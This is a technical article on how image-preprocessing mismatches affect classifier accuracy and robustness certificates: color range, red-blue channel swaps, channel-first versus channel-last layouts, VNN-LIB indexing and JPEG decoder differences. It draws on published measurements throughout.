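If it skips this step, white stays at 235, which is 20 levels too dark, and black stays at 16, which is 16 levels too bright. The picture looks slightly faded. Only grays between 54 and 173 stay within 8 levels of their correct values, so almost any photograph with bright highlights or deep shadows would fall outside a radius of 8/255.

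The opposite mistake is to expand values that are already full range. A gray of 200 becomes 214, everything from 235 up turns white, and everything from 16 down turns black, permanently losing the detail in those ranges. A raw NV12 frame has no label for its conversion formula or range, so neither mistake raises an error. PNG files can have the same problem because a decoder may ignore the limited-range flag in the cICP chunk.

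### Effects on accuracy

No published controlled study seems to have tested an ordinary photograph classifier on the same files with and without their color profiles. The arithmetic shows that a certificate often can't cover the difference, but it doesn't show how many labels would change.

The closest experiment is in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (Ji, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), which studied a system that detects and grades prostate cancer. The researchers scanned a glass slide with patches of known color to make an ICC profile for each of four laboratories' scanners, then used Pillow's ImageCms to convert the tissue images to sRGB. On 1,161 images, the system's confidence estimates became more reliable and its grading improved significantly. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the calibration slide.

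That result supports using color profiles to make images from different scanners match. Ji and colleagues also made a profile for the scanner that produced the training images, so the result doesn't measure a mismatch between two programs that read the same file. A review of pathology software, *Developing image analysis pipelines of whole-slide images*, warns that a new scanner may change the color profile and invalidate a trained model. A later study protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, includes a plan to test physical color calibration again.

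For ordinary photographs, the closest measurement is of errors in white balance, the correction cameras make for the color of the light. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) describes an experiment with ten altered versions of each color image in ImageNet's validation set, covering five color temperatures and two photo-finishing styles. The accuracy of standard classifiers such as ResNet-50 fell by about 10% in most cases. Classifiers are therefore sensitive to color shifts across a whole image, but the 10% figure can't be used as an estimate for color profiles, because a white-balance error can be much larger than the difference between two profiles.

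## What happens when red and blue are swapped?

If a program passes BGR data to a network trained on RGB, the network receives every pixel with red and blue swapped. The program runs normally, and most predictions may still be right. The swap lowered classifiers' accuracy by 7–19% in one set of phone tests. It also moves almost any color photograph far outside a certified region. Swapping the red and blue input channels in the network's first layer fixes the problem, as long as the normalization constants match.

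### Where the two orders come from

OpenCV's developers chose BGR because camera makers and software companies commonly used it at the time, according to the programming publisher Packt. Windows bitmap files, for example, store blue first. Packt's own example is weaker. It cites COLORREF, the number Windows uses for a color, which has the form 0x00bbggrr. Ordinary PC processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so the bytes of a COLORREF value are in memory in the order red, green, blue. The tutorial site PyImageSearch quotes OpenCV's founder, Gary Bradski, who blamed the choice on "the Roman horse's ass", an allusion to a popular tale that railway tracks owe their width to Roman chariots.

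Caffe followed OpenCV in using BGR channel order. Most later frameworks chose RGB, but OpenCV never switched. Pereira de Magalhães (2012), in *Improve documentation about imread and cvtColor function behaviour*, complained that the manual did not clearly state the channel order of imread, the function that loads an image. In the documentation for the version 5 pre-release, OpenCV calls the default setting IMREAD_COLOR_BGR, which makes the order clear.

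Other packages have imread functions that return channels in the opposite order from OpenCV's. The one in cv3, a Python package built on OpenCV, returns RGB by default. If a developer moves old OpenCV code to cv3 without deleting the BGR-to-RGB conversion, that conversion will turn correct images back into BGR.

Since a swap preserves the tensor's shape and range of values, neither a shape check nor a range check can notice any of this.

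### Which networks expect which order

A network's name doesn't determine its channel order. The table gives the conventions for some common ImageNet weights, as documented by PyTorch and by Keras, another widely used deep-learning library.

| Network | Weights from | Order | Values before the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | RGB | 0 to 1, then normalized |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | BGR | 0 to 255, minus a mean per channel |
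| VGG16 | PyTorch | RGB | 0 to 1, then normalized |
| VGG16 | Keras | BGR | 0 to 255, minus a mean per channel |
| Inception v3 | Keras | RGB | −1 to 1 |
| MobileNet | Keras | RGB | −1 to 1 |

The Keras preprocessing functions for ResNet-50 and VGG16 convert RGB images to BGR, the order these weights expect. OpenCV already loads images as BGR, so if a developer passes one straight to these functions, they reverse it to RGB.

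Published lists of the channel order each model expects can disagree. Qiu and colleagues describe Inception as a BGR network, whereas Li and colleagues give RGB as the convention for TensorFlow, whose Inception v3 they tested. Both could be right about different weight files, since a copy trained in Caffe would normally need BGR.

Neither RGB nor BGR is inherently better. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) reports that permuting the color channels and retraining did not significantly change the results. Training on BGR amounts to training on RGB with different random initial weights, so a swap causes a fault only when it happens after training.

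### How far a swap moves the image

A swap turns the pixel (R, G, B) into (B, G, R), so red changes by B − R, blue changes by R − B, and green stays the same. For a whole image,

L∞ distance = max |R − B|
L2 distance = √( Σ 2(R − B)² ) = √2 · ‖R − B‖₂

where the maximum and the sum run over all pixels.

Swapping red and blue turns an orange-brown pixel of (200, 120, 40) into a blue one of (40, 120, 200). The red and blue values each change by 160 levels, which is 20 times an L∞ radius of 8/255. The L2 distance is 160 × √2 ≈ 226 levels, or 0.89 on the 0-to-1 scale. One such pixel exceeds an L2 radius of 0.75, and three together exceed a radius of 1.5.

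Certificates are not much more likely to cover the swap when images are paler. An L∞ certificate with a radius of 8/255 covers it only if red and blue are within 8 levels of each other at every pixel. At 224 × 224, an L2 radius of 1.5 allows a root-mean-square gap of 1.2 levels between red and blue, and hardly any color photograph is that close to gray. Shrinking the image doesn't help much either, because a swap changes whole areas of color, unlike a difference in chroma upsampling.

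Swapping red and blue doesn't change gray pixels, since their red and blue values are equal. The same is true of some greens and purples, such as (90, 200, 90). A black frame, a gray ramp or an X-ray copied into three channels therefore produces identical tensors in both orders, and a test of the preparation code that uses only such images will pass even if the channels are swapped. To detect the swap, the test needs at least one pixel whose red and blue values differ, such as an orange one.

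### Means in the wrong order

Normalization can add its own error. For PyTorch's ResNet-50, the red mean is 123.7 and the blue mean is 103.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Someone who copies these constants from a program with the opposite channel order will subtract the red mean from the blue channel and the blue mean from the red channel.

The table shows how many levels the network's red input moves from its correct value. Blue moves equally far in the opposite direction. The figures don't account for the standard deviations, which differ by only about 2% between red and blue.

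| Error | Orange pixel (200, 120, 40) | Gray pixel (128, 128, 128) | Blue pixel (40, 120, 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors swapped, means correct | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Colors correct, means swapped | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both swapped | 140 | 20 | 180 |

Swapping only the means tints the picture slightly. A network may well tolerate this, but the change is usually too large for a certificate to cover, because every pixel moves by 20 levels, including the gray ones. On a 224 × 224 image, that is an L2 distance of about 25.

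When both are swapped, the two errors partly cancel for reddish pixels and add up for bluish ones. The resulting tensor contains exactly the right numbers in the wrong channels.

### Measured losses

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect most directly. They ran several image classifiers, including versions of MobileNet, in Android apps and fed them ImageNet photographs from storage instead of the camera. They introduced one preparation error at a time, keeping everything else as it was in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

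| Error | Loss of top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Wrong channel order | 7–19% |
| Wrong value range | up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

They attribute the spread in the channel result to how far each network relies on structure as opposed to exact pixel values.

The object detection tests used SSD and Faster R-CNN on COCO, a standard collection of labeled scenes. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which rewards both finding objects and naming them correctly. Wrong channel order or a wrong value range lowered mAP by up to 4%. Detectors start from lower scores, so a drop of this size can matter more. If the figure is in percentage points, a detector with a score of 38% would lose about a tenth of it.

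In a smaller test, Li and colleagues ran Inception v3 on a single photograph in RGB and in BGR, with everything else the same, and compared the five highest-ranked classes. They present this as an example of a "silent error", but one image isn't enough to tell how often such errors happen.

*MLModelScope* (2020), a paper on the evaluation platform that came out of the same work, suggests that, intuitively, the wrong channel order should make a model misclassify only images defined by their colors. An accuracy loss of up to 19% on ImageNet means either that many of its images are defined by their colors or that color also matters in images where its role is less obvious.

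More recently, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke four vision models in various ways to test whether an AI agent could find and undo the damage (*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*). One of the faults was a reversed channel order. Their main comparison included a fault only if it lowered the model's score by at least 10% of its original value in at least two of three trials. The reversed channel order met this threshold for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so it can also harm vision transformers, the newer type of network.

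The fault didn't qualify on DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel of an image, where it and two other faults lowered the score by 1% to 8%. Qiu and colleagues also found preparation errors had less effect on this kind of task. Color probably matters less for outlining a car than for telling apart two similar species of bird.

Some classes can lose much more accuracy than the average. Wagner et al. (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted how many correctly classified ImageNet images stayed correct after a change of channel order. In some classes, none did. Their reorderings moved all three channels, whereas a red–blue swap leaves green in place, so the worst-affected classes may differ. For a traffic-sign classifier, a loss concentrated in the red signs would matter more than the average loss.

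Training also affects how much a model depends on color. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes tests of robot-control models on grayscale images. The standard model's success rate fell to nearly zero, but a model trained on images with artificially varied lighting succeeded about 90% of the time with or without color. These tests removed color rather than swapping red and blue, but a model that ignores color would probably work after a swap too, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the error.

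### Why the network still seems to work

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time, so a classifier whose accuracy falls from 75% to 60% still appears to work. A developer may blame the drop on the camera, the lighting or the conversion to a phone format.

Accuracy stays high because a swap leaves shapes and textures in place. The standard formula for brightness gives green a weight of 0.587, red 0.299 and blue 0.114. Green doesn't change, so brightness changes by only (0.299 − 0.114) × |R − B|. For the orange pixel, brightness changes by about 30 levels, while red and blue each change by 160. Most edges between light and dark areas therefore remain.

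The three channels also carry much of the same information. *Channel Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that they are strongly correlated and reports that a small vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.49% with all three channels to 29.39% with red alone. Randomly leaving out channels during training raised accuracy with red alone to 68.86%. So one channel contains nearly enough information to classify the photographs, but a network always trained on all three doesn't use it well.

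Some evidence suggests that networks represent color separately from shape. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) matches a channel swap in an image to an orthogonal transformation of the model's feature vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If a swap mostly rotates the color information and leaves the rest unchanged, later layers can still recognize a dog by its outline.

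### Exchanging the first layer's weights

The obvious repair is to correct the preparation code. Sometimes that isn't possible, for example when a camera's hardware delivers BGR, and then a developer can change the network to match. The first layer multiplies each color value by a weight and adds up the results. If W(o, c) stands for the weights of filter o for channel c, the repaired weights are

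W′(o, red) = W(o, blue)
W′(o, green) = W(o, green)
W′(o, blue) = W(o, red)

Suppose a first-layer filter has weights of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 for red, green and blue at one position. The pixel (200, 120, 40) contributes 100 + 12 − 12 = 100. If red and blue arrive swapped, the original weights give 20 + 12 − 60 = −28. Exchanging the red and blue weights restores the correct value, −12 + 12 + 100 = 100. When this is done throughout the first layer, later layers receive the same numbers as they would from the correct image, so their weights don't have to change. In ResNet-50, the first layer has 9,408 of the network's roughly 25 million weights.

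With this repair, Li, Cai and colleagues' agent restored the full accuracy of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 in all six runs with this fault. General-purpose remedies did much worse. Retraining all the weights on 500 labeled images recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy on ResNet-50 and lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy further.

Because the weights now match the swapped data, the certificate carries over with its full radius, apart from rounding. Each filter in ResNet-50's first layer sums 147 products, and swapping the channels can change the order of addition and so slightly change the floating-point result. In Murray's tests of ordinary networks, rounding mattered only at radii far below those in published certificates.

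The normalization constants matter more. If red and blue are swapped but the code still subtracts the red mean from the first channel, exchanging the weights matches each color to the right weights but leaves it with the wrong mean subtracted. Red ends up about 20 levels too high and blue about 20 too low, well outside a radius of 8/255. This error may not show up in accuracy. Li, Cai and colleagues normalized the swapped images with the constants in their usual order, and their reference repair, which only exchanged the weights, still recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy.

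The simplest way to make the repair exact is to swap the red and blue entries in the lists of means and standard deviations as well. If a developer can't change those lists either, they can build the correction into the first layer's weights and a constant offset. According to Li, Cai and colleagues, this offset is exact for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into separate patches. In ResNet-50 it is slightly wrong along the edges of the image, because the first layer adds a border of zeros for which the offset is incorrect.

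## What happens when channel-first and channel-last layouts are confused?

If one program writes an image with the channels last and another reads the same numbers with the channels first, nearly every color value ends up at the wrong pixel, in the wrong channel, or both. This breaks up the shapes in the image, which a red–blue swap would leave intact. Most networks reject a tensor whose axes are in the wrong order, so the error usually goes undetected only when the numbers arrive without tensor dimensions or with the wrong ones. Verification is vulnerable to this error because its standard file format, until recently, identified each input value by a single index.

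### Two ways to number the same values

Computer memory is one long row of cells, so a program needs a rule that turns the position of a color value into a cell number, or offset. Let C, H and W be the number of channels, rows and columns, and let n, c, h and w be the image, channel, row and column of one value, all counted from zero. The two layouts use these rules:

NCHW: offset = ((n·C + c)·H + h)·W + w
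NHWC: offset = ((n·H + h)·W + w)·C + c

The last index in each formula changes fastest. In a 224 × 224 image, the green value of the top-left pixel is therefore at offset 50,176 in NCHW, after the whole red plane, and at offset 1 in NHWC, right after the pixel's red value.

With a single channel, both formulas reduce to (n·H + h)·W + w, so a grayscale image has the same order in memory in both layouts.

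Some chips use another layout. The format in Intel's *FPGA AI Suite Handbook* (2025) packs the channels into chunks of a fixed size and pads the last chunk with zeros. With 16-value chunks, each RGB pixel takes up 16 values, 13 of them zeros. AMD's *Tensor Format Conversions* explains how developers can read the required format from the compiler's output and convert their data by hand.

### A 2 × 2 image in the wrong layout

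Take a small orange patch with the RGB values (200, 120, 40) and (210, 130, 50) in the top row and (220, 140, 60) and (230, 150, 70) in the bottom row. In NHWC order, its 12 values are

200, 120, 40, 210, 130, 50, 220, 140, 60, 230, 150, 70

A program that reads this list as NCHW takes the first four numbers as the red plane, the next four as green and the last four as blue.

| Pixel | Correct RGB | RGB after misreading | Largest difference |
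|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 200, 120, 40 | 200, 130, 60 | 20 |
| Top right | 210, 130, 50 | 120, 50, 230 | 180 |
| Bottom left | 220, 140, 60 | 40, 220, 150 | 180 |
| Bottom right | 230, 150, 70 | 210, 140, 70 | 20 |

Only the first and last numbers in the list keep the correct pixel and channel. Four others are in the right channel but at the wrong pixel, and the remaining six are in the wrong channel. For example, the top-left pixel's green value of 120 becomes the top-right pixel's red value. The L∞ distance between the original and misread images is 180 levels, more than 22 times a radius of 8/255, even though the four original colors are nearly the same.

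In a 224 × 224 photograph, the misread red plane contains the top third of the picture, the green plane the middle third and the blue plane the bottom third. Each original row has 672 values, so it fills three rows of the new plane. The left, middle and right parts of the row are stacked vertically, each stretched to three times its width. A uniformly orange image becomes a repeating pattern of orange, violet-blue and green, at an L2 distance of about 140 from the original.

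A layout error also changes grayscale photographs, which a red-blue swap leaves unchanged. The error moves their pixel values to the wrong positions, so only something like a blank gray frame stays the same.

In 2019, Li and colleagues ran TensorFlow's Inception v3, which was trained on NHWC images, on one photograph in each layout and described the top predictions as "very different". A tensor in NCHW shape wouldn't fit this network's first layer, so the misordered values presumably reached it in the shape it accepts, but they don't explain how. They also didn't measure accuracy over a set of images, so their test shows that the fault can change a label without an error message, but not how often it does.

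### Transpose, reshape and memory format

Several operations turn an array of shape (H, W, 3) into one of shape (3, H, W), but only some are correct. A transpose, which PyTorch calls permute, is correct. In NumPy, image.transpose(2, 0, 1) makes the value at [h, w, c] available at [c, h, w].

The call image.reshape(3, H, W) returns the same shape with the wrong contents. A reshape keeps the values in their existing order and only divides them up differently, so on the 2 × 2 patch it produces the scrambled image in the table. The two calls are easy to mix up, and checking the output's shape won't reveal the mistake.

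PyTorch's channels_last setting changes only the order in which PyTorch stores a tensor's values in memory. The shape is still (N, C, H, W), and x[0, 1, 5, 7] is still the green value in row 5, column 7. PyTorch tracks the storage order with strides, the number of elements to move forward in memory for one step along each axis. For a 3 × 224 × 224 image, the strides are normally 50,176 for channels, 224 for rows and 1 for columns. With channels_last, they are 1, 672 and 3.

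Developers use channels_last because some processors run convolutions faster on data in that order. Every index still returns the same value, so the preparation difference is zero and a certificate remains valid, apart from any effect of rounding inside the network.

Code that ignores the strides can still scramble the image. For example, a C++ program might read 150,528 numbers starting at the memory address of a channels_last tensor and treat them as NCHW, when they are stored in NHWC order. The same can happen after a correct transpose, because NumPy and PyTorch normally change only the strides and leave the values where they are. Calling PyTorch's contiguous function before reading the memory puts the values into NCHW order.

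### When a layout error raises no error message

The first layer of PyTorch's ResNet-50 requires three channels on the second axis. A tensor of shape 1 × 224 × 224 × 3 has 224 there, so the program stops.

The same kind of check can catch an error deeper in a network. *deploy warning error transpose may not be supported* (npi, 2025) describes a model that needs NHWC for one type of layer and NCHW for another, so it transposes its data in between. The compiler for Axelera's AI chips warned that it might not support the transpose. The program then failed because it could not match a tensor of shape [1, 160, 1, 1] to one of shape [1, 192, 256, 160]. If the 192 had been 160, the shapes would have been compatible, and the program could have applied values meant for channels to rows.

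Flattening removes this protection. The VNN-COMP report by Ladner and colleagues includes a benchmark of fully connected networks, in which each first-layer neuron receives the whole image as one list of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values in either layout, so the list has the right length even when the layout is wrong.

ONNX models can also leave the lengths of some axes open. A convolution still fixes the number of channels, so such a model normally rejects a color image in NHWC. But if height and width are open, it accepts a 640 × 480 image with those two axes exchanged. A model that leaves every axis open and begins by flattening its input accepts either layout. ONNX's *Flatten* operator turns a tensor of any shape into a two-dimensional matrix, so 1 × 3 × 32 × 32 and 1 × 32 × 32 × 3 both become 1 × 3,072.

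Many serving programs accept images over a network as raw bytes, with the shape stated separately. At four bytes per value, a 224 × 224 color image takes 602,112 bytes in both layouts. If the client sends NHWC data but states the shape as 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, both the byte count and the shape look correct.

Exchanging height and width is a milder error, but the tensor's shape doesn't reveal it when the image is square. In NumPy, image.T reverses all the axes and turns (H, W, 3) into (3, W, H). The colors are right, but the picture is mirrored across its diagonal, so a tree lies on its side. This would probably harm accuracy about as much as the 90-degree rotation in Qiu and colleagues' phone tests. Most of the image sizes that Ladner and colleagues list are square, but the MetaRoom benchmark uses images of 32 × 56 pixels.

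### Which pixel is X120000?

In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems, a property file lists a lower and an upper bound for each variable (X0, X1, X2 and so on). The file doesn't record which pixel each variable stands for. For a 224 × 224 color image, X120000 is a blue value in row 87, column 160 if the program that wrote the file flattened the image in NCHW order, but a red value in row 178, column 128 if it used NHWC order.

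In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023), the format's developers, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, allow two notations for tensors with several axes. They recommend writing out every index, as in X_1-0-1, because it is clearer. The alternative is a single number computed in row-major order, where the last index changes fastest, as in both offset formulas above.

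But the formula they print does the opposite. For a tensor with axis lengths d₁, d₂ and d₃, it comes to

k = i₁ + d₁·i₂ + d₁·d₂·i₃

In the printed formula, the first index changes fastest, which is column-major order. For a channel-first image, k is c + C·h + C·H·w, which is the NHWC offset with height and width swapped. In the 2 × 2 example, the green value of the top-right pixel is X5 in row-major NCHW order, X4 in NHWC order and X7 by the printed formula. The formula is probably a mistake, since NumPy and ONNX both flatten in row-major order, but a developer who implemented it literally would still attach most bounds to the wrong values.

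The loading function in the verifier NNV returns the input bounds as two plain vectors, according to VeriVITAL's documentation, *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. Code that needs an image must then reverse the flattening. NNV runs in MATLAB, which stores arrays with the first index changing fastest, so a plain reshape there gives a different result from the same call in NumPy.

If the bounds are in the wrong order, the verifier checks a box centered on a scrambled image instead of the intended one. If the network gives the scrambled image the wrong label, the center of the box is already a counterexample, and certified accuracy falls. If the network happens to give the right label, the image can still count as certified, although the proof doesn't cover any images near the actual photograph. The drop in accuracy would probably be noticed in a large test set, but it would be easier to miss in a benchmark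 like the traffic-sign one, which uses only three images per network.

Perturbing the wrong value is a harder mistake to notice. One benchmark in the contest runs the network VGG16 on problems that range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Suppose a script writes the photograph in the correct order but uses the other layout's formula to choose which value may vary. The network still classifies the unperturbed photograph correctly, and the proof is valid, but it covers changes to a different pixel from the one its author intended.

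The contest's check on counterexamples catches some ordering errors in verifiers. If a tool orders its inputs differently from the model, its counterexamples will often fail when the organizers run them in ONNX Runtime, the standard software for running ONNX models. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. A false proof of robustness is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. An ordering error in the property file can pass all these checks, because every tool and ONNX Runtime use the same file.

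Published accounts of the problems with VNN-LIB 1.0 don't document a layout error. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers implemented "mutually incompatible variants" of the format because it had no formal syntax. Ladner and colleagues add that each team had to write its own parser, which led to subtle differences in what the tools accepted.

Written descriptions of a benchmark don't reliably show the layout either. In the VNN-COMP report, the same team gives the input size of its CIFAR-100 networks as 32 × 32 × 3 and that of its object detector as 3 × 52 × 52. The first may be the customary way to write an image's size. The team's TinyImageNet entry has an input of 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288 values, but the report's overview lists 9,408, which would fit a 56 × 56 color image. The team may crop the images, but a reader would need to inspect the model file to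 be sure.

### What declared shapes can catch

Version 2.0 of the format replaces the single number with ordinary indexing. Daggitt (2025) announced it in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A file first declares the input's shape, such as [1, 3, 224, 224], and then refers to values in the form X[0, 1, 5, 7]. Roy and colleagues' type rules require each reference to have one index per axis, each index to be within that axis's declared length, and the ONNX model to have the declared shape. A file written for a 1 × 224 × 224 × 3 input therefore fails against a 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 model before verification starts. The release came with software libraries that run these checks.

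Adoption was quick. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 contest had both a 1.0 and a 2.0 version, and the organizers want to use only 2.0 next year. In 2026, tools could still use the 1.0 files if they didn't support a feature of the new format.

The new rules check the lengths of the axes but not their meaning. The shape [1, 3, 224, 224] doesn't specify which of the last two axes is height and which is width, so a square image can still have them swapped. For a network that takes a flattened image, a declared shape such as [1, 3072] gives no more protection than before. Converting old files is also risky, because turning X5 into X[0, 1, 0, 1] requires assuming a flattening order. If that order is wrong, the new file still passes the type check.

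### Converters that add or remove transposes

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a VNN-LIB file and an ONNX model together specify a verification problem. If a converter changes the order of the model's inputs, the bounds in an unedited VNN-LIB file apply to different pixels.

Converters may change the axis order because ONNX's convolution takes NCHW data, while TensorFlow networks usually work in NHWC. A converter can handle this by putting a transpose before each convolution and the reverse transpose after it. When a transpose is directly followed by its reverse, an optimization step can delete both.

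A transpose at the start of the model needs the most care. Suppose a converted model takes a 1 × 224 × 224 × 3 image and transposes it before the first convolution. A developer later removes that transpose to save time and declares the input as 1 × 3 × 224 × 224. The new model is correct as long as every program that uses it switches to NCHW. But a version 1.0 property file written for the old model still has 150,528 bounds, the same number the new model expects, so a verifier can load it without an error and certify a box around a scrambled image.

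A similar error can occur inside the network. VGG16 flattens a block of 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 values before its first fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each value. If the network was trained in NHWC, a converter to NCHW must either restore the NHWC order before flattening or rearrange the weights. If it does neither, the sizes still match, but the layer multiplies values by the wrong weights. Correcting the image preparation can't fix this, and a certificate for the original network wouldn't apply to the converted one.

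Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, examined 200 resolved bug reports for tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. In 65 of them, the converter produced a model that ran but behaved incorrectly. They traced 11 of these to problems with tensor shapes, and they also mention a TensorFlow case in which an optimization step inserted an incorrect reshape. They don't count layout errors separately, so 11 is not an estimate of how common those are.

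Tools for AI chips often change the layout again. In *Error message during optimization stage*, Koehler complained to the chip maker Hailo that its software had changed a model's input from [batch, 1, 224, 224] to [−1, 224, 224, 1] "without notice". Koehler took some time to notice the change because the resulting error messages were vague. The image had one channel, so its values would have been in the same order in memory either way, and only the stated shape differed. In *Onnx parser miss image input format*, another Hailo user reports that a color-image model's input of [1, 6, 3, 256, 704] appeared as [256, 704, 3] after conversion. The color axis had moved to the end, so data in the original order would no longer match the expected layout.

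Even converters from the same company can produce different layouts. *AIPC* (Wu, Su and colleagues, October 2026), a paper mainly by Qualcomm engineers, tests AI agents that move PyTorch projects onto Qualcomm's chips. It explains that Qualcomm's QNN converter may change a model's inputs and outputs to NHWC, while its QAIRT converter usually keeps the original layout. Serving code written for one converter's output may therefore scramble images when used with a model from the other.

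Wu and colleagues list "tensor-order mismatches", all-zero outputs and errors from reduced numerical precision among the faults that can remain after a successful conversion. They conclude that developers need to automatically compare the converted model's outputs with reference outputs. None of the failures in their results tables is a layout error, so the paper supports warning developers about these mismatches but doesn't show how often they occur.

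Their experiments also show why a team might change the layout on purpose after verification. In tests on an object detector, the agent switched the model from NCHW to NHWC in all three runs where it had Qualcomm's optimization instructions, and in none of the three runs without them. The switch reduced the processor cycles on the model's critical path by 7.4%. An exact layout switch preserves the certified radius, as long as the serving program transposes its images to match.

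## How often do decoder differences change a prediction?

Replacing one common JPEG decoder with another rarely changes whether a classifier is right. In a 2021 comparison, switching between OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg changed the accuracy of 13 networks by at most 0.04 percentage points, but in another experiment in the same paper, FFmpeg lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. When five phones read the same files, a network classified 0.64% of the images correctly on some phones and incorrectly on others. Tests that include NVIDIA's DALI show accuracy differences of up to 2 points, but resizing probably causes some of the difference. No published study appears to have measured certified accuracy under a decoder change.

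### Thirteen networks and four decoders

In 2021, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet for testing differences in image preparation. It contains the same photographs decoded by OpenCV, Pillow or FFmpeg, and resized in six different ways. They saved the results as arrays, which avoids a second round of JPEG compression. To compare decoders, they resized every image with Pillow's bilinear method and changed only the decoder. They also tested DALI, although the dataset doesn't include images decoded with it.

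The table shows top-1 accuracy, in percent, for four of the 13 networks.

| Network | OpenCV | Pillow | FFmpeg | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 62.942 | 62.962 | 62.976 | 64.938 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.720 | 69.718 | 69.716 | 70.860 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.398 | 77.380 | 77.408 | 78.140 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.110 | 79.094 | 79.102 | 79.770 |

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so ResNet-50 got 38,699 right with OpenCV, 38,690 with Pillow and 38,704 with FFmpeg. The largest spread between these three decoders for any network was 0.04 points, or 20 images. (The paper's text puts the difference below 0.01 points, but nine of the 13 networks in its own table exceed that.)

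DALI is the exception, because every network scored 0.7 to 2.0 points higher on its images than on Pillow's. This is surprising because a network normally does best on images prepared the same way as its training images, and Wang and colleagues state that all the networks were trained on images that Pillow had decoded and resized.

### Networks trained with DALI

*SysNoise* extended the comparison in 2023 to 26 ImageNet classifiers. The researchers trained the networks with DALI and tested them with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. They also tested the conversion to YUV and back. The table gives the accuracy losses in percentage points for some of the networks. The decoder column is an average over the alternative decoders.

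| Network | Accuracy with DALI | Loss with other decoders | Loss after YUV round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.94 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96 | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.10 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.32 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

Within a family, smaller networks mostly lost more when the decoder changed. For example, RegNetX-400M lost 1.63 points, while the larger RegNetX-3.2G lost 0.61. But MCUNet, a tiny network designed for microcontrollers, lost less than ResNet-101.

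In the YUV round trip, convolutional networks lost at most 0.26 points, while the vision transformers lost 0.46 to 1.21. The Swin transformers were the most sensitive to the round trip even though they were the least sensitive to the decoder, so a network that tolerates one preparation difference may not tolerate another.

If the color components keep their full resolution, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that rounding during the round trip can change blue by at most two levels, and red and green by at most one. An L∞ certificate with a radius of 2/255 would then still cover the result. If the hardware stores the colors at 4:2:0, which the paper says is usual, the changes at color edges can be far larger. It isn't clear which resolution the experiment used.

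Changing the decoder barely affected object detectors. On COCO, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.02 points of mAP, and the largest was 0.04. *SysNoise* concludes that decoder differences matter for classification but hardly at all for detection and segmentation. However, the researchers trained the detectors and segmentation networks with Pillow and the classifiers with DALI, so the comparison varies the training decoder as well as the task. The segmentation test used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes normally distributed as PNG files. Decoders should read PNG files identically, so the loss of at most 0.005 points there is weak evidence about JPEG.

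### Does the DALI gap come from decoding or resizing?

The two studies are not independent. With DALI, the four MobileNetV2 networks in *SysNoise* have the same accuracies as those in the 2021 paper, to the precision printed, and the losses match too. *SysNoise* states that these networks were trained with DALI. If so, the 2021 paper describes them incorrectly, and DALI appeared better there only because it matched the program used in training.

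In *SysNoise*, the average and largest decoder losses are nearly equal for almost every network. ResNet-50, for example, lost 0.98 points on both measures. Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg therefore all produced about the same loss, which suggests that the loss comes from something specific to DALI's images.

One candidate is antialiasing, which makes each pixel in a shrunken image an average over all the old pixels it replaces. Plain bilinear resizing reads only the four nearest pixels. Pillow's bilinear method includes antialiasing, but OpenCV's doesn't. DALI's linear method now includes it by default, though a message in NVIDIA's *Interpolation methods* shows that this is a change from earlier behavior. The networks may well date from before the change, but neither paper gives its DALI version.

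The 2021 results allow a rough test of the effect of resizing. With the decoder fixed, switching from Pillow's bilinear resizing to OpenCV's raised ResNet-50's score from 77.398% to 77.996%, which is 81% of the way to its DALI score. Across the 13 networks, the switch closed between 44% and 89% of the gap between the Pillow and DALI scores. We would expect this from a network trained on images resized without antialiasing.

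Resizing can cause a loss of this size. In a discussion on torchvision's code repository, NicolasHug posted results for ShuffleNet, a small classifier, whose accuracy fell from 69.348% to 68.280% when images were resized without antialiasing. PyTorch's *Resize* warns that such differences may significantly change a network's performance. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO object detectors, tells users to turn off DALI's antialiasing so that its resizing matches OpenCV's.

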